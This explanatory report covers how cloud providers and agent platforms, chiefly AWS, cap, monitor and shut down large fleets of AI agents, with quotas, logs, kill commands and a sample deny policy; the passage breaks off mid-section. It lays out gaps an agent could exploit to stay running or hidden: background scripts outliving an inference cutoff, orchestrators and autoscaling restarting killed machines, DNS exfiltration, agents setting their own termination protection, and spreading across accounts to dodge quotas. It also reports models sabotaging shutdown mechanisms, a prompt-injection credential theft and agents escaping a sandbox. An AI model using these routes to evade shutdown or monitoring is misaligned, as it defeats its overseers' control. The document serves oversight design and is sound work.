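# How cloud providers can monitor and shut down large numbers of AI agents

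## How AI agents run on rented machines, and who can stop them

An AI agent is software that runs an AI model and a set of tools in a loop to carry out a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can read files, run commands, search the web and go on to the next step without human input. Each running copy is an agent instance, and one company may run a fleet of thousands at once. Companies usually rent the computers from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or Modal. The Atlantic Council's *Cloudbusting* describes the arrangement as metered, on-demand access to computing resources, in which the customer specifies the work and the provider runs it.

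Because the provider controls the machines, it can limit how many a customer starts, observe at least part of what they do, and switch them off. How much control this gives the provider over agents depends on how much of each agent it hosts, which is often less than people expect.

### One step of an agent's work

Suppose a software company uses an agent to find out why a test keeps failing. Each step begins with inference, the running of a trained model to produce output. The model runs on accelerator chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and produces a few lines of text requesting another run of the test. The text has no effect outside the chips until a second program, the harness, turns it into a command and sends it to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer or container. The sandbox executes the command. The harness then adds the result to the record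 of the task and calls the model again.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) bases much of his account of stopping on the division between a model and the program that carries out its requests. He points out that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and a conventional program with access to the mail account sends the email. Whatever text the model produces, someone can stop that program by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

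Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells a service called Managed Agents that runs the parts of an agent separately. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Anthropic's engineers first put everything into one container, so when the container failed, the whole session was lost. The harness now runs outside the sandbox and calls it like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text. The session, a log of events, is stored outside both. If the sandbox dies, the harness passes the failure to the model as a tool error, and if the model tries again, a new sandbox starts from a standard recipe. If the harness crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event. This design makes the service reliable, but it also means that when someone destroys one part of a running agent, the remaining software treats the loss as a fault and can repair it.

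The parts of an agent system don't have to belong to one company. Anthropic runs the sandboxes by default, but Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced that customers can instead put them on their own machines or with Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel, while the loop that drives the agent stays at Anthropic. In the setup described in Daytona's guide, Anthropic runs the model, the loop and a queue of pending work; the customer runs an orchestrator, a program that creates, starts and stops sandboxes; and Daytona rents out the sandboxes. Shell commands and file edits go to the sandbox, but Anthropic's servers carry out web searches and calls to outside services such as a project tracker.

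No party in this arrangement hosts the whole agent. Daytona's machines store the files and run the shell, but web searches don't pass through them. Anthropic has the session, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes as a log of every model call, tool call and result. A background program that returns no output would leave little trace in that log.

A customer can instead download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run the model, harness and sandbox together on rented chips. One cloud provider then hosts everything, and the developer cannot shut the agents down.

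### The machinery underneath

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own operating system. Someone who rents a "server" for a website usually gets one, on hardware shared with other customers. A container is lighter. It isolates a program but shares the core of the operating system with other containers, according to Koyeb's *What is a microVM?*, so it starts quickly but provides less strict separation. Daytona's sample set-up gives each agent session a container with two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A micro virtual machine is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts almost as fast as a container. According to AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology*, AWS wrote one, Firecracker, because existing virtualisation did not suit event-driven and sometimes short-lived work. Vercel runs each Managed Agents session in its own Firecracker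 machine.

Cloud companies separate the control plane, which creates, changes and deletes rented machines, from the data plane, which runs them. When a customer launches a virtual machine, according to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, the control plane finds a physical host with capacity, allocates a network interface, prepares storage and generates credentials. Once the machine is running, it belongs to the data plane. According to Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS*, machines that are already running carry on if the control plane fails or someone shuts it off. Blocking the control plane therefore stops a fleet of agents from growing but doesn't stop the agents already running. Deletion is also a control-plane action, so an outage there could leave a customer with running agents and no ordinary command for ending them.

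A quota is the provider's limit on how much of a resource one account may use, or on how fast it may start more. A customer with a quota of 500 machines gets an error when requesting the 501st. Autoscaling is software that starts and stops machines automatically to match demand. A customer might set it to keep fifty machines running, and the software then replaces any that fail. AWS recommends that customers set up this "self-healing" themselves. It is useful for a web shop, but it also means that shutting down agents' machines one at a time may achieve nothing until someone lowers the target number.

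An agent identity is a separate digital account for an agent, with its own permissions. A company could let a bookkeeping agent read invoices and later withdraw that permission without changing any employee's login.

Confidential computing hides a workload from the cloud provider by keeping the machine's memory encrypted while the processor works. A hospital, for example, can process patient records on rented hardware whose owner cannot read them. If an agent ran this way, the provider would be unable to see most of what it was doing, but could still see that the machine was running and turn it off.

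### Five places to stop an agent

| Place | What a stop does | Who holds the lever | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Refuses further model output | Whoever serves the model: usually the developer, sometimes a cloud provider, or the customer if it runs an open-weight model | Programs already started in the sandbox |
| Sandbox | Ends the machine that executes commands | The customer, through its orchestrator; the sandbox provider | The harness, the model, and any tools that run elsewhere |
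| Network | Blocks traffic to and from the sandbox | The customer, through firewall and gateway rules; the provider, on its own network | Work inside the sandbox; tools that another company operates |
| Identity | Withdraws the agent's permissions | The customer's administrators; the services that accept the identity | The model and the sandbox; access through any other credential |
| Account | Closes everything one customer has with one provider | The provider | Parts of the agent at other companies or in other accounts |

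Inference is the narrowest chokepoint, because an agent needs it to decide on every step, and refusing it works wherever the sandboxes are. OpenAI has built a switch for this, called Control Room, for its own research jobs. It cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, as Raj reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). The research process may keep running without model output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Processes started by commercial agents can also outlast a cutoff. Daytona's shell keeps background programs alive between tool calls, so a script that the agent launched before the cutoff, for instance to copy a database, could still finish.

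Ending the sandbox kills that script but may not end the agent. For each new piece of work, Daytona's sample orchestrator looks for the session's sandbox by name, restarts it if it has stopped, and creates one if it finds none. If a provider only deletes a suspicious sandbox, a replacement could therefore appear with the next piece of work. The customer can prevent this by also stopping the orchestrator, and Anthropic can prevent it by ending the session. Pausing the sandbox instead of deleting it preserves its files, for up to 30 days in Daytona's set-up, and an investigator may want them.

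How well a provider can cut off an agent at the network depends largely on how many routes the agent's traffic can take out. AWS sells a design with only one route, in which the runtime that hosts the agent sends traffic only to a gateway that controls which tools the agent can reach. Closing the gateway leaves the agent running but unable to affect anything outside. With Managed Agents on Daytona, a firewall around the sandbox blocks less, because web searches and calls to outside services leave from Anthropic's servers. Blocking all of the sandbox's traffic would still stop the agent from running shell commands there, because the small program that runs them has to fetch them from Anthropic over the same network.

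Identity controls work best when the agent cannot read the credentials. Anthropic originally kept credentials in the same container as the code the model wrote, so an attacker could steal them by planting instructions in something the agent read and getting it to look at its own environment. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the tokens for custom tools into a vault, and a proxy now fetches them for each call. Whoever controls the vault can cut off an agent's access to a service without finding its sandbox. Access is harder to cut off when agents delegate to other agents, because each sub-agent may hold its own credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual scheme in which revoking one agent's authority also voids every credential derived from it. The scheme could only bind services that check credentials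 through it, and a password that an agent had copied from elsewhere would still work.

Closing the account is the bluntest of the five. It shuts down everything the customer runs at that provider, including its agents and any website or payroll system hosted there, but nothing the customer runs elsewhere. Perez argues that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but that none can stop all of it. That fits the arrangement of Anthropic, Daytona and customer well. It seems too strong for an open-weight agent that runs entirely inside one cloud account, where the provider can end every part at once. Even there, Perez is right that halting a system does not cancel tasks it has already scheduled or recall instructions it has already sent.

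### Training the model and boxing it in

Developers use a different set of measures to control agents. They train models to refuse harmful requests, publish usage policies, and monitor what the models do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff observed failures that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment (its disposition to do what its developers intend) and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Most of these measures aim to change or catch the model's behaviour, but the pause worked whether or not the model was well behaved.

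Perez concludes that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. He cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing orders that take priority over anything a user types, made most models more likely to resist. Perez acknowledges that these situations were contrived. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the rarer kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. But an agent that obeys anyone's order to stop is hardly more governable than one that resists. Perez also reports that one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger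 had changed his display name to match the owner's.

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, the AWS engineer Brooker makes the same case from the builder's side. He argues that people want agents because they improvise, and that this makes it hard to give strong guarantees about them through internal constraints. He would instead put a deterministic layer around the agent, which is the kind of product he works on. In his example, the layer lets a refund agent issue refunds only below 500 dollars. This check compares two numbers, so no wording in a prompt can override it. But it checks only the amount of each refund, and would allow a thousand improper refunds of 499 dollars unless someone wrote a second rule.

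Infrastructure controls are software, and an agent may find flaws in them. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox and reached the open internet. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends testing for such failures with a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to systems and ceased all activity. The organisation should run the drill on agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what several can do together.

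### What providers sell and what they keep

Many of the tools cloud providers have for stopping agents are products that customers operate themselves, such as the command that deletes a machine, firewall rules, agent identities and gateways of the kind Brooker describes. These tools act inside the customer's own account, and only when the customer uses them. Customers won't use them if they haven't noticed a runaway fleet of agents, or if they started the fleet to commit fraud. A person or agent who steals the customer's administrator credentials gains control of these tools and can also start more machines.

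The provider can also suspend an account, and it has the final say over quotas, though customers may ask for higher ones. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of inference, lists four measures for companies that serve models: slowing a customer's access, suspending a customer or workspace, retiring a version of a model, and shutting down the platform itself in a catastrophe. A developer such as Anthropic is in the provider's position here and has the same power over the companies that rent its agents.

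None of these requires the customer's consent, and an agent holding the customer's credentials cannot switch them off. But a provider needs a reason to use them, and it may see only a sandbox, encrypted memory, or traffic that looks like any other customer's. The published procedures are also slower than the term "off-switch" suggests. *Beyond Training* finds that four vendors offer only part of its list. For Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, it points to the standard process for retiring a service, which includes notifying customers and helping them move to a replacement.

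## Starting a large fleet on Amazon Web Services: what limits the number

Suppose the software company whose agent investigated a failing test now wants thousands of agents working at once, one on each open bug in its product. The company only has to raise a number in a configuration file to request them, but the number it gets depends on the limits AWS has set for its account, the chips available to run the model, and its budget.

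AWS offers two main ways to run a fleet of agents, and their limits are very different. On EC2, its general service for renting virtual machines, the customer starts machines and installs its own agent software. On Bedrock AgentCore, a newer service, AWS manages the machines, and the customer supplies the agent's code and opens a session for each piece of work. A session normally corresponds to one agent instance.

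### From one machine to thousands

When the company's software requests machines on EC2, AWS checks the request against the account's quota. The quota used to limit the number of machines, but AWS (2019) changed it to limit the number of virtual processors (vCPUs), so a customer can use the same quota for many small machines or a few large ones. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, each quota covers one account in one region. A region is a group of data centres in one area, such as northern Virginia.

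The default quotas are very low. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists 5 vCPUs for standard machines and zero for every family of machines with accelerators. Towards the Cloud's *How to Fix AWS EC2 vCPU Limit Error* shows the same limit of 5 in an error message from AWS's ordinary cloud. Cloudsoft, a software company, recorded a much higher default of 1,152 vCPUs for standard machines when AWS introduced the new way of counting. The owner of a new account now has to get the quota raised before running even a modest fleet on EC2.

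AWS also limits how fast an account can launch machines, using a scheme called a token bucket. The tokens are permits, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model produces. Each account has a bucket of permits that refills at a steady rate, and once the bucket is empty, the customer can launch machines only as fast as new permits arrive. In AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, as it stood in July 2024, the bucket for launches held 1,000 permits and refilled at 2 per second. If each machine uses one permit, a customer launching 5,000 machines gets the first 1,000 at once and waits about 33 minutes for the rest. Permits for terminating machines refilled ten times as fast.

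AgentCore's default quotas are much higher than EC2's. The table lists the EC2 defaults alongside those in AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, as of September 2026.

| Limit | Default | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 standard machines, per region | 5 vCPUs | On request |
| EC2 machines with accelerators, per region | 0 vCPUs | On request |
| AgentCore sessions at one time | 5,000 in each of two US regions; 2,500 in each other region | On request, through AWS's quota console |
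| New AgentCore sessions | 25 a second | On request |
| Size of one AgentCore session | 2 vCPUs and 8 GB of memory | Fixed |
| Length of one AgentCore session | 8 hours | The customer sets it in the session's configuration |
| AgentCore browser sessions at one time | 1,000 | By support ticket |
| Calls to tools through AgentCore's gateway | 200 a second for the whole account | On request |

EC2 raises an account's quotas automatically as its usage grows, according to *AWS EC2 Instance vCPU On Demand Based Limits*, a note by the security vendor Blue Hexagon. A customer who wants a sudden increase has to request it. AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, advises customers to add up the vCPUs they use and plan to use, then add 10 to 30% as a buffer.

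AWS raised AgentCore's default limit to 5,000 sessions in July 2026 so that teams could go into production without requesting an increase, according to AI Radar's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore increases default runtime quota limits* (2026). Renascence's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Quotas Rise 5x* (2026) reports that the largest of the July increases was fivefold. Under the published defaults, an account that can rent only 5 vCPUs on EC2 can run AgentCore sessions with a total of up to 10,000 vCPUs in northern Virginia alone.

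After a request passes the quota check, AWS still has to find a physical host with room, and capacity has been short lately. El Español's *AWS se centra en el control de los agentes IA* (2026), a report on AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2026, describes processors and memory running out, and constraints on energy and water. A customer can reserve EC2 capacity in advance, but the reservation counts against the quota even while unused.

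The machine then boots, and the agent on it needs an identity and credentials before it can use other services. At the same conference, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). AgentCore allows 11,000 workload identities per account in a region and creates at most 20 a second by default. If the company gave each of 5,000 agent instances a separate identity, creating them would take a little over four minutes, slightly longer than opening the sessions.

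Finally, a scaling rule keeps the fleet at the intended size. On EC2, customers usually use autoscaling for this. On AgentCore, the company's own software can open a session for each new bug report, and AWS shuts down a session's machine after 15 minutes of inactivity unless the customer has set a different limit. The eight-hour limit on each session does little to restrict the fleet, because software can open a new session and give it the old one's notes. At 25 new sessions a second, a customer can replace all 5,000 in 200 seconds.

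That launch rate matters more when tasks are short, because the average number of sessions running at once equals the number started each second multiplied by how many seconds each one lasts. With one-minute tasks, 25 starts a second can sustain only 1,500 sessions, however high the quota on simultaneous sessions is. Once tasks last longer than 200 seconds, the quota of 5,000 limits the fleet instead.

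Agents can also have to wait for shared services. If all 5,000 used AgentCore's gateway to reach their tools, the account-wide limit of 200 calls a second would allow each agent one call every 25 seconds. An agent that reads a file and runs a test every few seconds would spend most of its time waiting, unless those operations ran inside its own session.

### Why a machine for thirty seconds of work is affordable

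An agent may need a sandbox for half a minute. If a virtual machine takes a minute to boot, two thirds of the time it runs is spent starting up. Customers used to avoid this by keeping machines running between tasks, which wastes money, or by packing many tasks into containers on one machine, which separates the tasks less strictly.

Firecracker, which AWS released years before today's agents, removed much of this trade-off because its machines start quickly enough to be disposable. In June 2026 AWS began selling such machines as Lambda MicroVMs. They start from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted, which AWS says takes under a second. Each can run for up to eight hours, and customers do not pay for idle capacity. Novita AI (2026), a smaller provider that also uses Firecracker, claims an average start time of under 200 milliseconds. Both figures come from the vendors,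 but even a full second would add little to a thirty-second task.

A Lambda MicroVM behaves much like an ordinary computer. Customers can open a shell inside it and run containers, according to *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* (2026), although at launch AWS offered only ARM processors, in five regions. One intended use is as a sandbox for Anthropic's Managed Agents. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes the same division of work as with Daytona, except that AWS provides the sandboxes. The customer's software launches one MicroVM per Claude session, after Anthropic notifies it that the session is running. A limit at either company can therefore limit the size of the whole fleet.

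Sandboxes are now cheap. Northflank, a competitor of AWS, charges $0.01667 an hour for each vCPU and $0.00833 for each gigabyte of memory, so a sandbox with 2 vCPUs and 8 gigabytes costs about 10 cents an hour, or less than a tenth of a cent for thirty seconds. Northflank claims to be about six times cheaper per vCPU than Lambda MicroVMs and 1.6 times cheaper per gigabyte, which would put the AWS equivalent near 31 cents an hour. Northflank has an interest in making AWS look expensive, though it concedes that AWS's customers can suspend an idle machine and stop paying for computing.

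AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes on 9 November 2026, according to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026). They let a customer who already runs containers on EC2 put each one in its own Firecracker machine at no extra charge. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists the limits on performance and density: the sandboxes have no direct access to accelerators, a customer can run at most five per vCPU, and on processors that run two threads per core the customer loses half the computing power. At that density, 5,000 sandboxes need at least 1,000 vCPUs, while the default EC2 quota would allow 25 sandboxes.

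AWS presented these sandboxes again at re:Invent in December, and Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) lists them among the hardware launches. TechRadar's *‘We're building the foundation for the agentic era’* (2026) quotes Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, calling agents the "new super users" of its services. He also said they need computing power within milliseconds. AWS announced new machines with its 192-core Graviton5 processor, which Amazon describes as built to handle large numbers of concurrent environments. Some of the machines have extra network bandwidth for agents, and some have up to 3 terabytes of memory. An agent's sandbox mostly needs ordinary processors like these, while its model needs accelerators, so a shortage of either can stop a fleet from growing.

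### A bound on the number of agents

Three of the limits fit into one formula. Let N be the number of agents running at once:

N ≤ min(Q, G·T/(r·d), B/c)

Q is the session quota. G is the number of accelerators serving the fleet, and T is the number of tokens each accelerator produces per second across all the agents it serves. The model produces r tokens a second while writing for an agent, but it writes for only a share d of the time because the agent also waits for commands to finish. Each agent therefore uses an average of r·d tokens a second, so the accelerators can supply G·T/(r·d) agents. B is the hourly budget, and c is the cost of running one agent for an hour.

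In an example with invented but plausible numbers, the company has a quota of 5,000 sessions and the use of 1,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. Its model generates 50 tokens a second for each agent, 40% of the time, so an agent averages 20 tokens a second. The budget is $10,000 an hour, and each agent costs $0.50 an hour.

| Limit | Calculation | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Session quota | Q | 5,000 |
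| Budget | 10,000 / 0.50 | 20,000 |
| Accelerators | (1,000 × 2,000) / (50 × 0.4) | 100,000 |

The AWS quota is the first limit on the fleet's size, followed by the company's budget and then its supply of accelerators. At 5,000 agents, the company spends $2,500 an hour and uses only about 50 of its accelerators. If AWS raised the quota to 30,000, the company could afford to run only 20,000 agents.

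The cost of $0.50 is the least certain of these inputs. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026) lists Ergo, an open-weight model for agents that Amazon launched at the conference, at $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written. An agent averaging 20 tokens a second writes 72,000 an hour, which costs about 22 cents. A sandbox adds 31 cents, bringing the total to 53 cents before counting reading. Agents read far more than they write, because the harness resends the record of the task to the model at each step. If an agent read ten times as much as it wrote, reading would add 72 cents, and the budget would support about 8,000 agents. If an agent cost more than $2 an hour, as it easily could with a more expensive model, the budget would become a tighter limit than the quota.

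AWS has started to sell a way to enforce the budget. Its new Bedrock Gateway attributes each request for model output to a person or application and lets customers set budgets for users and groups, El Español reports. Once a budget runs out, the gateway can block further requests, according to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. Without enforcement, a runaway fleet could exceed B long before anyone read the bill. But customers set their own budgets, so the gateway doesn't stop a customer who wants a dangerous fleet and can pay for it.

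The formula leaves out the inference quotas that AWS sets for each model on Bedrock, which many customers will face. Companies that use a model through Bedrock have no accelerators of their own to count. AWS Fundamentals, a third-party reference site, counts 1,106 quotas for Bedrock, of which customers can ask to raise 461. The quotas include caps on requests per minute to particular models. Where there is a cap on tokens per minute, it replaces G·T in the formula. The 5,000 agents in the example write 6 million tokens a minute, so a cap of 3 million would halve the fleet or, more likely, slow every agent to half speed. AgentCore has a similar quota for extracting long-term memories from agents' work, set by default at 150,000 tokens a minute, or 30 for each of 5,000 agents.

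The number of agents is also a poor measure of how much work they do. Suppose an agent in the example spends 4 seconds writing 200 tokens at each step, then waits 6 seconds for a command to finish. If its model is replaced with one that writes 400 tokens a second, the speed that MarketBeat reports for Ergo, each step takes 6.5 seconds instead of 10, and the agent averages about 31 tokens a second. If the chips' total output stays the same, they can supply 65,000 of these agents instead of 100,000, and the smaller fleet completes as many steps. A cap on the number of agents would not account for this difference in speed, since 5,000 of the faster agents do the work of about 7,700 of the slower ones.

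### How large fleets are already

Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 concurrent agents on one of its internal platforms in September 2026, six times AgentCore's default quota in its largest regions. At the rates in the example, such a fleet would need about 300 accelerators and cost $15,000 an hour, which is well within a large developer's means. A developer that large can run its own chips or negotiate for capacity, so we can learn little about the largest fleets from default quotas.

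Sandbox companies are preparing for still larger numbers. *What 100,000 concurrent sandboxes has taught us so far* (Snelling, 2026) describes an attempt by Snelling's company, ComputeSDK, to test how different providers handle 100,000 sandboxes at once. The first version created up to 10,000 sandboxes from a single virtual machine, but that machine's one network connection and one internet address became the bottleneck, so the results measured the customer's side instead of the providers'. ComputeSDK postponed the full test to 17 June 2026 to rebuild it. An ordinary customer who wants tens of thousands of agents would have the same problem, and would also need to spread the software that starts and tracks them across multiple machines.

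The limit across AWS as a whole is much higher, and it is rising. Rediff's *AWS CEO Matt Garman Unveils Vision For AI Agentic Era* (2026) reports Garman's statement at re:Invent that AWS installs an AI chip every 14 seconds and plans to deploy two million more Nvidia processors over two years. At the example's rates, one chip supplies 100 agents, so two million could supply 200 million at once if they did nothing else. Customers will use many of them for training models and work unrelated to agents. Computer Weekly's *AWS CEO Garman pitches 'billions of agents' as enterprise AI future* reports that Garman had projected "billions of agents" a year earlier. That number is possible only if most of the agents are idle most of the time or need far less chip capacity than in the example.

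### Do quotas work as a safety limit?

Quotas have an advantage over most of a provider's other tools because they apply before anyone suspects a problem. The 5,001st session fails even if AWS hasn't noticed that the fleet is misbehaving and doesn't know what the agents are doing. If a bug made an agent start copies of itself without end, the quota would stop the growth within minutes, without any engineer having to act. Cloudsoft recommends limits partly as a precaution against thieves who take over an account to mine cryptocurrency, and the same limits would restrain a hijacked account used to run agents.

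But AWS designed these limits for other purposes. It says the AgentCore quotas help keep the service stable and available for all users. AWS limits the rate of EC2 requests "to help the performance of the service", and an answer on AWS re:Post explains that this prevents one customer from using up shared resources. A limit set for these reasons will rise when AWS has more capacity, whether or not agents have become safer, as happened in July 2026 when AWS raised the AgentCore defaults. AWS also earns money from usage, so it has a reason to raise quotas that hold back paying customers.

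Customers can also get more sessions without persuading anyone that their agents are safe. They can request a higher quota through a web console or, according to Blue Hexagon, from a program. An agent with the right administrator credentials could therefore submit the request itself, although AWS might refuse it. Often no request is necessary, because each region has its own quota. One account using the two large US regions and four others can run 20,000 AgentCore sessions on default settings, which is enough to make money the binding limit in the example above.

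The quotas limit the number of machines and sessions, which are imperfect measures of the number of agents. One type of AgentCore session, which runs on EC2 machines in the customer's own account, can hold up to 20 agents. On an ordinary EC2 machine, the customer can run as many harnesses as fit in memory, because the model's heavy computation happens elsewhere. If tasks are short, a customer could also open more than two million sessions a day in one region at the default launch rate without ever having more than 5,000 running at once. For some kinds of harm, such as sending fraudulent messages, the daily total matters more than the number of agents running at the same time.

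The most serious weakness of these quotas is that each covers only one account at one provider. A customer who opens a second account may get a second set of default quotas unless AWS connects the two. This is one reason for proposals to make providers verify their customers' identities. Renting from other providers is even easier and requires no deception. Novita AI offers thousands of parallel Firecracker machines, and Northflank can run its sandboxes on its own platform or in a customer's accounts at AWS, Google and Microsoft. A company with 5,000 sessions at AWS and 5,000 more at two competitors could be within every quota, and none of the three providers would know the fleet's total size.

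## Watching and stopping a fleet on Amazon Web Services

Suppose the software company's 5,000 bug-fixing agents are running in northern Virginia, and some of them start probing other companies' servers. Someone has to notice, decide what to do and send an order to every machine. AWS supplies tools for all of this, but the customer operates most of them, and AWS has designed its machines so that its own staff cannot look inside them.

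### What AWS can record from outside a machine

AWS can learn a lot about a fleet without seeing anything the agents read or write. Every request to create, change or delete a resource goes through the control plane, and the CloudTrail service records who made the request, when, from which IP address and whether it succeeded. If an agent tried to create an administrator account for itself, the attempt would usually appear in the log within about five minutes. Reads of individual stored files aren't logged unless the customer pays for extra logging, so without it an agent could copy thousands of documents out of storage and leave no entry.

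AWS's network records, called flow logs, list the addresses at each end of a connection, the amount of data and whether the firewall let the traffic through, but not the contents. The customer has to turn them on, and by default they group traffic into ten-minute windows. AWS also measures each machine's processor load, disk activity and network traffic, normally every five minutes. Billing records are the slowest, because charges can take many hours to appear.

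How useful these records are depends on what the agents are doing. Agents that scan the internet for vulnerable servers are easy to spot because they open short connections to thousands of addresses. Agents that send fraudulent messages through a popular webmail service open encrypted connections to one well-known address, which looks like ordinary office traffic. Processor load is even less useful. A cryptocurrency miner runs its processors at full capacity, but an agent spends much of its time waiting for its model to respond, so its machine looks like a lightly used web server.

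AWS's hosted agent services can record much more. AgentCore reports the number of sessions, their errors and resource use. If the customer adds tracing to the agent's code, AgentCore also records model calls and tool calls in order. Bedrock can save full prompts and answers if the customer turns this on. According to S&P Global (2026), another tool, AgentCore Evaluations, analyses agents' behaviour and can pick out unexpected or unauthorised actions. On plain EC2, the customer would have to build all of this.

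### What the Nitro design hides from AWS

AWS has used a design called Nitro since 2017 to divide its physical computers into virtual machines. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, explaining the design. AWS stripped down the hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart, so that it does little except divide up the processors and memory. Networking and storage run on separate computers inside the same enclosure. AWS can therefore count or block a virtual machine's traffic on those separate computers without accessing the memory in which the customer's programs run.

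AWS says that its staff cannot log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's machine. Engineers maintain the hosts through a restricted set of commands, which AWS logs. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine these claims.

This protects customers, but it makes complaints about agents harder to judge. An AWS employee might see 5,000 machines opening connections to a hospital's servers, but couldn't look inside one to find out whether the hospital had ordered a security test. AWS could still switch the machines off, but it would have to base that decision on traffic records, the complaint and whatever the customer said.

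Nitro Sandboxes have what AWS calls a confidential mode, in which even the customer's own administrators of the host machine cannot read what runs in a sandbox. The customer can withhold passwords until a sandbox has proved cryptographically which software it is running. This protects secrets if someone hijacks the host, but it also prevents the customer's security team from using the host to inspect a suspicious agent. The team should still be able to end the sandboxes, because the host launches and manages them.

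### From one session to a whole organisation

The table lists the main ways to stop agents on AWS, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Lever | Command or policy | Who may use it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | `aws bedrock-agentcore stop-runtime-session` | Anyone in the customer's account with permission to stop sessions | Other sessions; files and memories stored outside the session |
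| Terminate a machine | `aws ec2 terminate-instances` | Anyone in the account with permission to terminate machines | Data in storage services; most extra disks |
| Isolate a machine's network | `aws ec2 modify-instance-attribute --groups`, naming a firewall group with no rules | The customer's network or security administrators | The machine, with the agent still running on it |
| Deny actions across accounts | A service control policy, applied with `aws organizations attach-policy` | Administrators of the organisation's management account, or people to whom they delegate the task | Machines already running; the management account itself |

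Ending an AgentCore session destroys its micro virtual machine and everything in its memory. The stop command ends one session at a time, so stopping 5,000 sessions requires a script and a list of session identifiers. As with Daytona's sandboxes, the customer first has to stop the program that hands out work, because AgentCore opens a new machine if more work arrives under an old identifier.

On EC2, one command can shut down many machines. AWS normally gives each operating system a few minutes to shut down in an orderly way, and an agent may keep working during that time unless the operator adds an option to skip it. Customers can prevent accidental termination by turning on termination protection, which makes AWS refuse the command until someone turns the protection off. An agent with permission to change this setting could use it to protect its own machine.

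Terminating a machine destroys the contents of its memory, which an investigator may want. To preserve them, the operator can instead isolate the machine by moving it into a security group, AWS's name for a set of firewall rules, that allows no traffic. AWS's firewall keeps track of open connections, and some of them can continue after the rules change. To cut those off immediately, the operator has to block traffic for the whole subnet, the section of the network the machine is in. Neither measure blocks requests to AWS's own DNS service, which looks up the addresses of websites, and a program can send out small amounts of data in the names it looks up. AWS sells a separate DNS firewall to prevent this.

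AgentCore offers a cleaner way to isolate agents if its gateway is their only route out. The gateway's rules are written in Cedar, a language in which a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. One rule forbidding every tool would therefore cut off all 5,000 agents at once, and the security team could examine them while they kept running.

The broadest lever works on whole accounts. Large companies usually have many AWS accounts, grouped into an organisation, and a service control policy sets the most that anyone in those accounts may do, including the accounts' own administrators. This one would stop new machines, new work for AgentCore and calls to models on Bedrock:

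```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "ec2:RunInstances",
      "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntime",
      "bedrock:InvokeModel*"
    ],
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

The policy prevents an agent that gets its model from Bedrock from deciding on another step, although it doesn't terminate anything. It also works against stolen credentials for the accounts it covers, because AWS checks the policy on every request, wherever the request comes from. But it would also stop the company's customer-service chatbot if that ran in the same accounts, so a company that expects to need the policy should keep its agents in accounts separate from its other applications. If only one agent misbehaves, the company can still withdraw that agent's permissions through IAM for Agents.

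These controls work only within AWS. If an agent has copied a password for a code-hosting site or started a job at another cloud provider, shutting down its machine does not revoke the password or stop the job.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a version of the stand-down drill that also checks for work an agent has already handed to another system. An employee gives a test agent several harmless tasks, including a pending notification and a queued account update, then withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone else then checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials failed and any delegated tasks ended; Tsipursky doesn't accept a green light on a dashboard as proof.

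### Why terminated machines come back

On EC2, autoscaling launches new machines whenever the number of healthy ones falls below the customer's target, whatever the cause. If a security engineer terminates 5,000 machines in an autoscaling group with a target of 5,000, autoscaling starts launching replacements, each running a new copy of the agent.

To stop this, the engineer has to change the target:

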